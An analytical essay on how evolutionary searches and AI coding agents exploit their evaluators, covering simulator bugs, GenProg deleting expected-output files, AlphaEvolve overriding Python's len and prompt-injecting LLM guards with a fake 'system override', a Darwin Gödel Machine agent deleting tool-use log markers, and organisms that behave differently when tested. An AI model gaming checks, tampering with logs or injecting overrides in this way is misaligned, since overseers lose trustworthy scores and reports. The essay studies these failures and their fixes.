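The factor here is 1.04, so after 100 steps, or one simulated second, the weight has about 50 times its original energy. A weight that swings ten times more slowly gains only 4% in the same time. If friction removed about 10% of the energy each second, the slow weight would still come to rest as it should, while the fast one would speed up. A programmer who tested only slow movements would not notice the problem, but a search that rewards speed favours the movements with the largest errors.

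Halving the time step helps, though the fast weight's energy still grows about sevenfold in a second. In this example, using the new velocity to calculate the new position works better because it stops the energy from building up. The published version of the creature simulator used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and adjusted the time step.

The jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code. If the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way, the resulting error threw the creature into the air. Once such bugs were gone, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics. The project's web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* by Sims, mentions a video of outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

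Other physics software has had similar problems. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes a later re-implementation of the creatures and warns of flaws in off-the-shelf physics engines. During the development of NERO, a video game released in 2005, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls. The cause was a little-known bug in the commercial game engine.

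A simulator can also fail when a number becomes too large. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, evolved programs to stop aircraft that hook onto a cable as they land. Each program was a formula made from basic arithmetic and, in some runs, operations such as IF or SIN. After every 10 metres of cable, the program calculated a new brake pressure from the length of cable unwound and the speed of the drum. A simulator calculated the forces, and the evaluator gave penalties if the aircraft went too far or if the strain on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot was too high, with zero as a perfect score.

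Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 the search produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, which made Feldt suspicious. The programs were creating a force too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Three of the four requirements in the published scoring system set only an upper limit on a force or deceleration, so a reading of zero would satisfy all three. The account doesn't explain how the overflow became zero. Ordinary floating-point numbers become infinity when they overflow, so the zero may have come from a later division or conversion.

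The published programs performed much worse. The best of the 80 failed 392 of 10,000 simulated landings, and the average one failed about 1,300, so Feldt had probably closed the loophole by then. The paper warns that the evaluation environment is "a single point of failure" because every program depends on it.

That warning also applies to conclusions about the real equipment. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) analysed 400 programs from the same system, found that none had overstrained the cable, and suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. This is a sensible way to learn from evolved programs, but a simulator that reported large forces as zero could have led to the same suggestion.

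Joystick moves were enough to exploit a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks with about 1.7 million weights to play eight Atari games. Each network received images of the screen and chose joystick moves. Each round, the search made 798 slightly different networks, scored each on one game and combined the best 50 into the starting point for the next round.

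One network finished the first level of Q\*bert and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game didn't advance to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. The previous record was about 24,000. The researchers couldn't explain why this happened, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known about the bug either.

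Restricting the language would have helped little here because the exploit used the same moves as ordinary play. Removing any of them would have made the game harder to play honestly.

### Solutions that relied on a chip or a rule engine

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested every candidate on a physical chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of logic cells that a user can rewire by loading new settings. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that specified the settings for a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. The task was to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

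The circuit had no clock for timing the tones. A signal crossed each cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasted about 100,000 times longer. Many people thought 100 cells couldn't do the job.

To score a circuit, the test equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

(1/10) × | k₁ × (sum for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum for 10 kHz) |

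A circuit that copied its input to its output should score zero, since both tones spend half their time at high voltage. But small measurement effects gave such circuits a slight advantage, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson therefore chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that copying the input scored exactly zero. This fixed the flaw in the evaluator without changing which circuits the search could produce.

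The score also rewarded small differences in average voltage, so the search could build on circuits that barely distinguished the two tones. Earlier experiments, which recorded only whether the output counted as high or low, had failed. By generation 1,400, the best circuit produced waveforms that would look absurd to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit separated the tones cleanly. The run took two to three weeks.

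To find which cells mattered, Thompson then held constant the outputs of as many as he could without affecting the circuit's behaviour. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Holding the output of one of these unconnected cells constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. The unconnected cells may have affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

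No setting of the bits in the action language could damage the chip, because all the internal connections ran one way and a circuit could never join two outputs together. But the language didn't guarantee that circuits would behave digitally. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that normally settles at a high or low voltage, and the search could wire gates together in ways that made them behave differently.

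Lehman and colleagues also describe a software case in which Babak Hodjat was testing an evolutionary system on the multiplexer problem, where a program uses control signals to decide which input to pass on. The system found a solution that seemed to have too few rules, so the researchers expected to find a bug in the scoring. But the solution was correct for every possible input. It relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules.

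A small multiplexer shows how order can save a rule. The output should equal A when the control signal S is 0, and B when S is 1. If the rules can run in any order, a complete set needs four:

- If S = 0 and A = 1, output 1.
- If S = 0 and A = 0, output 0.
- If S = 1 and B = 1, output 1.
- If S = 1 and B = 0, output 0.

If the engine stops at the first rule that applies, three are enough:

1. If S = 0 and A = 1, output 1.
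2. If S = 1 and B = 1, output 1.
3. Otherwise, output 0.

The shorter list relies on how the engine evaluates its rules. An engine that started with the last rule and treated it as always true would output 0 every time, which is wrong for four of the eight possible inputs.

### When relying on a quirk isn't cheating

The chip and the short rule list were legitimate solutions, since the circuit told the tones apart and the rules gave the right output for every input. The twitching swimmers' speed, however, came from an arithmetic error and would have disappeared in a more accurate simulator. All three relied on details of the interpreter that their designers hadn't intended them to use.

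The difference is whether those details will still be there when someone uses the solution. The rule list is safe as long as it runs on the same engine. Thompson's circuit worked across the 10°C range in which it had evolved. Outside that range, its output sometimes jumped briefly to the wrong voltage. That would be acceptable in a laboratory demonstration, but not in a product meant for outdoor use.

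Thompson also moved the final population of circuits to another part of the same chip. The previous best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the search regained perfect performance. The circuits therefore depended partly on the particular piece of silicon on which they evolved.

To get circuits that worked more widely, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The search could still produce any circuit it could before, but circuits that depended on one chip or temperature would score badly.

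A similar check works for simulators. If a robot's movement is realistic, a shorter time step should change it very little. In the spring example, halving the step cuts the energy after one second from 50 times the correct value to about seven times, a clear sign of a numerical error. This check would also have caught Cheney's vibrating robots, but it wouldn't catch a simulator that uses the wrong laws of physics.

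Strange behaviour alone is weak evidence of an exploit. Some of the simulated robots in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) gained forward momentum by swinging limbs that never touched the ground. People also swing their arms to jump further, so this motion may be physically valid even if it looks like a bug. Testing it in a more accurate simulator or on a physical robot would be a better way to tell than judging by appearance.

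Sometimes the answer depends on what the designer wanted. In another Q\*bert strategy, the character repeatedly lured an enemy into following it as it jumped to its death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the character lost a life but earned enough points to win it back. Lehman and colleagues say a known bug stopped the game from counting the death. On the first account, the network was trading lives for points within the rules. On either account, it ignored the rest of the level, so the strategy was good for collecting points but poor for completing the game.

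### What the anecdotes can and can't establish

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in the field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for a "greatest hits" collection. These are good evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of system, but they can't show how often. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing strange happened, and the editors had an incentive to choose striking stories. Many of the 32 are not exploits but parallels with biology or legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations.

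Surprises are also underreported, because researchers who find a bug usually fix it, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result. Lehman and colleagues think this is one reason experienced researchers know about such surprises but papers rarely mention them. Their conclusion that surprises are common is plausible, but they also suggest surveying researchers to find out how common.

Details can change in retelling. The collection describes Thompson's circuit as working only at the laboratory's temperature and exploiting peculiarities of one chip. The original paper gives a working range of 10°C and reports that the circuits adapted quickly to a new part of the chip. Many of the other accounts are more reliable because they come from people who were involved, though the five-in-a-row story was more than 20 years old when the collection appeared in 2020.

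To estimate how often exploits occur, researchers would need to report all their runs, including the uneventful ones. The Q\*bert experiment gives a very small sample. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on the game for the full time with the main settings, and one found the million-point bug. When they tested that network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, it scored low in 22 of the tests, so someone who tested it only once would probably have missed the bug.

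## Programs that exploited the code that scored them

The twitching swimmers and the distant moves in five-in-a-row came from searches whose candidates were body plans or network weights. When a candidate is a general program, the evaluator has to run it, often on the same machine as the scoring code. The program can return a bad answer that the evaluator accepts, and it may also be able to delete a file the evaluator needs or change what one of the evaluator's commands does.

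### Program repairs that passed the tests

In GenProg, a program-repair system, programs that pass more of the user's tests tend to have more offspring. Lehman and colleagues describe three exploits from GenProg experiments.

The program that returned an empty list came from an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. A simple way to do this is to compare each number with the next and reject the output if any pair is out of order. An empty list has no pairs, so it passes, as does a list with one number. This exploit required only a loose test. Checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have prevented it. Banning empty lists would have been a poor fix, since a correct sorting program should return one when its input is empty.

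In another experiment, a test function scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct outputs, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran, and the test function gave a perfect score if the files were missing, so other programs got perfect scores without any change to their own code. Denying the programs permission to delete anything in the files' folder would have prevented this, as would treating a missing file as an error.

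In a third project, which limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used almost none. These programs needed a command for waiting but no access to the evaluator or its data. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them. The account doesn't explain how a program that never finished could have done well on its tests.

### Functions that were negative between the tested points

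To check that a function was positive, Georgiev and colleagues tested it only at separate points. A small example shows how a search can exploit the gaps that this kind of check leaves.

Suppose the task is to find a function that is positive everywhere from 0 to 1 and has the lowest possible average. The evaluator calculates the average exactly but checks the sign only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A program submits

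f(x) = 0.1 − sin²(10πx)

| x | f(x) | Does the evaluator check this point? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.325 | −0.4 | No |
| 0.350 | −0.9 | No |
| 0.375 | −0.4 | No |
| 0.400 | 0.1 | Yes |

The function equals 0.1 at all eleven tested points, but its average is −0.4, which is impossible for a positive function. Testing twice as many points would catch this function but not 0.1 − sin²(20πx), which has the same average. Random test points work better here because the function is negative on about 80% of the interval. A search could still find a function with narrow, deep dips. If the dips cover 1% of the interval, ten random points will miss them about 90% of the time.

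The evaluator can check the gaps between test points if it has a limit on the function's slope. If the slope never exceeds L and the test points are h apart, the function can't fall more than L × h / 2 below the nearest tested value, so it is positive everywhere if every tested value exceeds that amount. Here L is about 31.4 and h is 0.1, so the tested values would have to exceed 1.57, and a tested value of 0.1 fails. But the test also rejects 0.1 + sin²(10πx), which is positive everywhere, unless the test points are less than about 0.006 apart.

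Georgiev and colleagues had a similar problem with numerical integration, which estimates an area from a function's values at separate points. The first task they gave AlphaEvolve was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Mathematicians had proved that the score couldn't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually found a highly irregular one that the code integrated incorrectly, which produced a score above that limit.

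They say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions, which are constant over steps of a fixed width. Restricting the language this way would let the evaluator calculate the score exactly, because the overlap changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps, so its minimum must occur at one of them. Step functions can still express good answers if there are enough steps. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve used 50,000 steps to raise the best known lower bound from about 0.902 to 0.961.

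### A list that changed the meaning of length

A mathematician quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but in Python it doesn't need to. This short definition shows how such an exploit could work:

```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
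```

Python lets each type of object define its own length. A candidate program can therefore define a type, `Points`, whose length method returns 1000, and then return `Points([3, 5, 8])`. When the evaluator calls `len` to count the items, it runs the candidate's code and gets 1000 instead of 3. Write-protecting the scoring file doesn't prevent this, because the candidate never changes that file.

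The evaluator could copy the items into an ordinary list before counting them. A safer fix would be to run the candidate in a separate process and accept only plain text from it, such as a row of numbers, so that none of the candidate's definitions reach the scoring code. Forbidding new classes would also block this exploit, but many legitimate programs use them.

The study followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It describes exploits as a frequent failure but doesn't count them. One participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

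### Tilings scored only on perfect squares

A program can also satisfy the evaluator without exploiting it and still not fully do what the prompt asked. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that exactly one square in every row and column is left uncovered, using as few tiles as possible. An easy arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For a 36 × 36 grid, that is 45 tiles instead of 70.

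The prompt asked for a program that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square. When the researchers tried one of them on other values of n, it was optimal for only some of them.

Only 45 of the whole numbers up to 2,025 are perfect squares, so the score didn't cover about 98% of the sizes in that range. The Olympiad question was about a 2,025 × 2,025 grid, and 2,025 is 45 squared, so the program produced the best tiling for that question. It's hard to call this cheating, but a perfect score was poor evidence that the program worked for every n.

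### A logic puzzle with language models as guards

Some evaluators contain language models, which a candidate can manipulate with text alone. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, each candidate program questioned three guards, all played by a cheap language model. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only about the prize behind Door A. After two yes-or-no questions, the program opened one of three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. Its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

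AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guards got confused by questions such as whether they would say yes if asked about a certain door. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs used prompt injection, which is text designed to override a model's instructions. The final version told the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, and it won $110 every time.

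This program no longer solved the puzzle, because a guard who followed the rules would still have lied. In its notes, AlphaEvolve openly proposed attacking the simulation, so anyone reading them could have spotted the exploit. In a related game, a cheap model acting as an oracle leaked answers it was supposed to keep secret.

### Searches for probes and jailbreaks

AlphaEvolve has also produced exploits in safety research. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used it to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. To test the probes, they needed jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards, so they also used AlphaEvolve in a companion search to improve a prompt for generating them.

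In the jailbreak search, AlphaEvolve sometimes made jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack, so missing data counted as success, as it had with GenProg's deleted files. Kramár and colleagues mitigated the problem by counting a missing response as a failure. They found that surprising failures like this were common.

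Luck affected which designs the probe search favored, because a probe's score depends partly on the random numbers that set its starting weights. The search tried about 2,500 designs. If all of them were equally good and their scores varied by chance along a bell curve, the best score would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. Training each design four times and averaging the results would halve this false advantage.

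Kramár and colleagues averaged over several training runs, but the final designs still improved less on new test data than the search scores suggested. Luck didn't explain all of the improvement, since the best design had a weighted error of 2.53% on the test data, compared with 3.53% for the type of probe the search started from. Retesting can expose a lucky design because its advantage tends to disappear, but an exploit usually gets the same high score again.

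### Deleting the evidence in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In a side experiment, researchers tried to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents, which rewrite their own code, from claiming to have used tools that they hadn't used. The agent's code wrote markers in its log whenever it used a tool, and the evaluator looked for false claims by checking for those markers in the model's ordinary text. One agent removed the code that wrote the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

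The agent ran in a sandbox and couldn't see the checking code. Hiding that code had made such exploits less common, but the evaluator still relied on a log that the agent could change. A log written by a program outside the agent's control would have been better evidence.

### How one exploit takes over a search

An exploit with a very high score is likely to become a parent, and its offspring may inherit the exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a search system whose settings could let an exploit spread quickly. Vesper keeps up to five programs on each of five islands. It chooses 70% of parents from the top 20% of scores and the rest from the bottom 80%. On a full island, the top 20% is a single program, so an exploit with the highest score there would be chosen as the parent 70% of the time.

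Suppose one program on a full island outscores all the others because of an exploit, all its offspring inherit the exploit, and each new program replaces the lowest-scoring one.

| Exploits on the island | Chance that the next parent is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 70% |
| 2 of 5 | 77.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 85% |
| 4 of 5 | 92.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% |

Under these assumptions, exploits fill the island after about five new candidates on average. The islands form a ring, and after every 50 programs Vesper copies the best ones to neighbouring islands, so two rounds of copying could take the exploit to all five islands. The exploit would spread more slowly if some offspring lost it.

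An exploit can also disrupt the search even if no later program descends from it. When the GenProg candidate deleted the target files, every program got a perfect score, so the scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, each new program searches for improvements to the best construction so far. If an invalid construction got an impossibly high score, programs that produced valid constructions would have little chance of beating it.

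### Checking programs before selection

To stop exploits from spreading, Vesper has a second agent inspect each program after it is scored. If the agent flags a program as exploiting the evaluator, Vesper doesn't use it as a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, with two runs per setting and 40 million tokens per run. Either OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex or the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote the programs, and the cheaper model did all the checking. In some runs, the agents could look up the results of earlier attempts.

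| Model | Could look up earlier attempts | Programs rejected as exploits | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without the check, GPT-5.2-Codex's programs reached scores above 10 billion. These scores were impossible, because the circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues left out all scores above 3 when they reported the best result for the runs without the check. This filter would miss an exploit that produced a score of 2.7.

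Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the check improved the search with GPT-5.2-Codex, but the best valid score was the same with and without the check in one comparison and lower with it in the other three. These differences are small and could be due to chance, since each setting had only two runs. The check also used part of the token budget. With GPT-5.2-Codex and no record of earlier attempts, Vesper produced an average of 338 programs per run with the check and 452 without it.

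It is also unclear why exploits didn't ruin the unchecked searches. Perhaps good packings were easy to find. GPT-5.2-Codex matched AlphaEvolve's result after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of the budget, so valid solutions may have appeared before exploits took over. The check might matter more on a harder problem.

The stronger model had more programs rejected, which Ishibashi and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. That is plausible, but the percentages reflect the checking agent's decisions, not verified exploits. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini also checked its own programs, so it may have missed exploits that it didn't recognise when writing them.

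Greater access to the project may also have made exploits easier to find. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenEvolve, where the model wrote each program in a single reply and couldn't explore the project's files. It produced about 1,500 programs per run, and the best score, 2.54142, was valid. Vesper's agents could read and edit the files in their own copy of the project and run tests. But they also had many more chances to improve each program, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of access.

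### Reviewing the setup and proving the result

Finding a loophole before a search starts can avoid a wasted run. The AlphaEvolve interface in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* includes a critique agent that checks the experiment's setup for known weaknesses. Users can also test the evaluator before starting a long run. The mathematicians found the critique agent helpful, but exploits were still common. The study didn't compare experiments with and without the agent, so the number of exploits it prevented is unknown.

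The mathematicians often ran a short experiment first, looked at what went wrong and restarted with a better evaluator. Kramár and colleagues recommend the same approach, as well as tracking measurements that the search doesn't optimize. If the main score rises while these lag behind, the search may be exploiting the evaluator or fitting noise.

For some mathematical problems, an evaluator can be written to credit only what it can prove. Georgiev and colleagues used one to search for the largest object that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so their evaluator moved the object in tiny steps and counted only the parts it could prove stayed inside the corridor. AlphaEvolve's best object had a proven volume of at least 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84. The proven volume was less than 2% below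 the estimate and still exceeded the estimated volumes of the two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

A formal proof, such as AlphaProof's for a Kakeya construction in three dimensions, can cover every case, including those the evaluator never tested. Georgiev and colleagues also compared Deep Think's formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In four dimensions, they had no exact formula to compare, and the argument was too difficult for AlphaProof in 2025, so they had to check it by hand.

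A proof of the wrong statement would not help. Even if AlphaProof had correctly proved that the tiling program was optimal for every perfect square, the program would still have failed on other grids.

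## What happened when actions or loopholes were removed

Researchers sometimes remove an action from a search, deliberately or by accident. More often, they find an exploit and change the scoring or the simulator to stop it. In both cases, the search continues with the remaining actions and loopholes, and it may reach the same result in a different way.

### Robots that worked around a missing action

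Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ecarlat and others, who searched for as many ways as possible to move a small box around a table with a robot arm. With a working gripper, the arm could push the box, pick it up and throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close. They expected the arm to do little more than push the box clumsily.

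The search still found a way to grip the box. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, moved the closed gripper closer to the base, and then swept the gripper quickly across the table. The impact with the box forced the fingers open, and they held it firmly. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

The researchers removed the command to open the gripper, but the fingers could evidently still move when something hit them. A mechanical lock would have kept them shut however the arm moved. These two measures differ in much the same way as a language restriction and an access restriction.

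In the second case, the action was removed by accident. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, to a target point in the air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that its main motor was disabled, so it couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia turned the whole robot. It repeated this until it reached the target.

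A person can turn a swivel chair similarly by swinging their arms slowly in one direction and quickly in the other. Friction holds the chair still during the slow swing but not during the fast one. The movement is therefore physically plausible, but a real robot arm could use it only if the unpowered joint turned fairly freely.

Lehman and colleagues put both cases under "unintended debugging", alongside the twitching swimmers. Miikkulainen (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, instead presents the arm's behavior as a creative solution that compensates for a hardware failure. The second description seems more accurate for the arm, because it did reach the target, so its score was valid, and the bug had made the task harder.

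It is less clear whether the gripper solution was an exploit, because that depends on why the researchers disabled the gripper, and the score did not account for their reason. The arm moved the box, which was the task the search scored. But the researchers had disabled the gripper to see what the arm could do without grasping, and the forced grasp undermined that experiment. Forcing the grasp would have been more serious if they had disabled the gripper to protect a fragile box.

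Miikkulainen describes an evolved gait that let a physical four-legged robot walk with one leg out of action. Cully and colleagues prepared a six-legged robot for similar damage by evolving a large collection of gaits in a simulator. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait of each kind. The search found a way to walk with all six feet off the ground, which they had thought impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this gait as a legitimate surprise. The sorting measured only foot contact, and a gait that doesn't need feet could be useful to a damaged robot.

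The forced grasp and the elbow whip were probably possible before anyone removed anything. An arm with a working main motor could have left it idle and whipped its elbow instead, but using the motor was easier. Removing the easier method led the search to a harder one.

### Repairs that led to another loophole

Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

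Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a tower that stood still would score nothing. But the search produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better than before, although they never jumped.

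Rough numbers show why a tall body did well under both scores. Suppose the pole is 70 centimetres long and nearly all its weight is at the top. The last column shows a third possible score, the rise in the centre of gravity from its starting height.

| Creature | First score (cm) | Second score (cm) | Rise in centre of gravity (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short body that jumps 7 cm | about 14 | 7 | 7 |
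| Pole that stands still | about 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Pole that falls on its head | about 70 | up to 70 | about 0 |

The third score would stop both tricks, but a pole that started flat on the ground and stood up would still raise its centre of gravity by about 70 centimetres without jumping.

Karl Sims had a similar problem when he evolved creatures to walk. He scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims then gave each creature time to fall or settle before scoring began. This worked because it removed the stored energy that every version of the trick depended on.

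William Punch worked with physicists to search for new arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, which the search used as its score. The search returned arrangements with all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, and the search then found low-energy arrangements that broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

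Lehman and colleagues don't explain the flaw in the model, but some simple energy formulas do fail in this way. One example, in arbitrary units, is

energy = 1000 · e^(−4r) − 10 / r⁶

where r is the distance between two atoms. At r = 3 the energy is slightly below zero, so the atoms attract each other weakly. At r = 1 it is about 8, so they repel each other, as real atoms do at close range. At r = 0.5, however, it is about −505, and it keeps falling as r approaches zero. A physicist who compared the formula with real materials would probably never test such short distances, but a search for the lowest energy would go straight to them.

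The second loophole had a different origin in each case. Krcah's new score created one, because the old score gave the pole nothing for falling. The second carbon flaw was probably in the model from the start. If stacking all the atoms at one point gave the lowest energy, the search would have kept returning that arrangement until the physicists ruled it out.

Sometimes a single change is enough to remove a loophole. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some successful networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by reversing whatever had happened last time. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

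### Organisms that passed two tests

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

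Copying rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. If a mutant performs a task with probability p, it passes the test with probability 1 − p, and the chance that it passes and then performs the task in the normal environment is

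p × (1 − p).

This is zero for an organism that always performs the task, because the test always catches it. It is highest, at 25%, for one that performs the task half the time.

Repeating the test would have made it harder to evade, but not impossible. An organism that performs the task half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten tests in a row. One that performs it a tenth of the time has a 35% chance, though it also benefits less often. More testing would have favoured organisms that rarely performed the task.

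Ofria's successful fix was to track copying rates along each family line and delete any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Because this measured copying in the normal environment rather than in a separate test, an organism could no longer behave one way in the test and another way afterwards.

### An oracle limited to yes or no

Georgiev and colleagues also had to close a leak in a game they built for AlphaEvolve. Each program it wrote had to identify hidden mathematical functions, which ranged from straight lines to very complicated formulas. A correct guess earned 1,000 units of play money, and the game ended after five wrong guesses. The program could buy three kinds of help:

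| Help | Price |
|---|---|
| The function's value at one point | 1 |
| A simple question to an oracle, a language model that had been given the function | 10 |
| Any question to a second language model, which had not been given the function and could write code for the program to run | 10 |

The early programs played as intended. They queried the oracle about properties such as periodicity, then gave the second model the answers and some sample values and prompted it to write code to find the exact formula.

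The researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions, which took hundreds of model calls, so they could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle. They had told the oracle never to reveal the whole function, but some ways of wording a question made it repeat the formula in its answer. One answer began by stating that it was straightforward to decide whether 1/(x+6) was periodic. The best programs then worked mainly by getting the oracle to reveal the function as quickly as possible.

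The researchers limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This closed the leak because a one-word answer can't contain a formula. But the cheap model often answered incorrectly, especially when the function or question was difficult, and it could no longer give an explanation that might have exposed a mistake. The default may also have added errors by turning a long explanation of why the answer was no into a "yes".

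In principle, a program could still learn a lot through such a narrow channel, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million functions and use only 200 units. But if each answer is wrong 10% of the time, all twenty will be right only 12% of the time. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would use 600 units and raise this to 57% if the errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since a model that misinterprets a question once is likely to misinterpret it again.

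With the yes-or-no limit in place, AlphaEvolve's programs still beat those from a version of the experiment that allowed no model calls. But the programs were less reliable than Georgiev and colleagues had hoped, partly because the second model, which was also cheap, sometimes wrote poor code. The researchers think better models would help, but they don't report how much the limit itself reduced the programs' accuracy.

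The limit also applied only to the oracle's replies. The guards in the logic puzzle answered yes-or-no questions too, and AlphaEvolve manipulated them through the wording of the questions.

### Why a pure restriction can't create exploits

If a designer forbids some candidates but leaves the interpreter and evaluator unchanged, every remaining candidate behaves and scores as it did before, so the restriction can't create new exploits. This argument doesn't cover Krcah's repair, which changed the scores, or a restriction that needs a new interpreter, which may have its own faults.

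The share of exploits among high-scoring candidates can still rise or fall. For example, a language might contain 20 legitimate high-scoring solutions, 50 versions of exploit A and 5 versions of exploit B.

| Candidates removed | Honest solutions left | Exploits left | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 55 | 73% |
| All of exploit A | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| All of exploit A and 18 honest solutions | 2 | 5 | 71% |
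| All of exploit A and 19 honest solutions | 1 | 5 | 83% |

Removing exploit A alone helps a lot. If the same restriction also rules out 18 of the honest solutions, nearly all the benefit disappears, and losing one more makes the share of exploits higher than it was at the start. In general, if a restriction keeps a fraction e of the exploits and a fraction h of the honest solutions,

new odds of an exploit = old odds × e / h.

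The restriction lowers the share of exploits only if it removes a larger fraction of the exploits than of the honest solutions. In the third row, it removes 91% of the exploits and 90% of the honest solutions, so the share hardly changes.

That restriction would also make the search much slower. If the language has a million candidates and the search draws them evenly, it finds a high scorer about once in every 13,000 attempts before the restriction. Afterward, only seven high scorers remain among roughly as many candidates, so it finds one about once in every 143,000 attempts. Finding a high scorer then takes more than ten times as long, and the one it finds is almost as likely to be an exploit as before.

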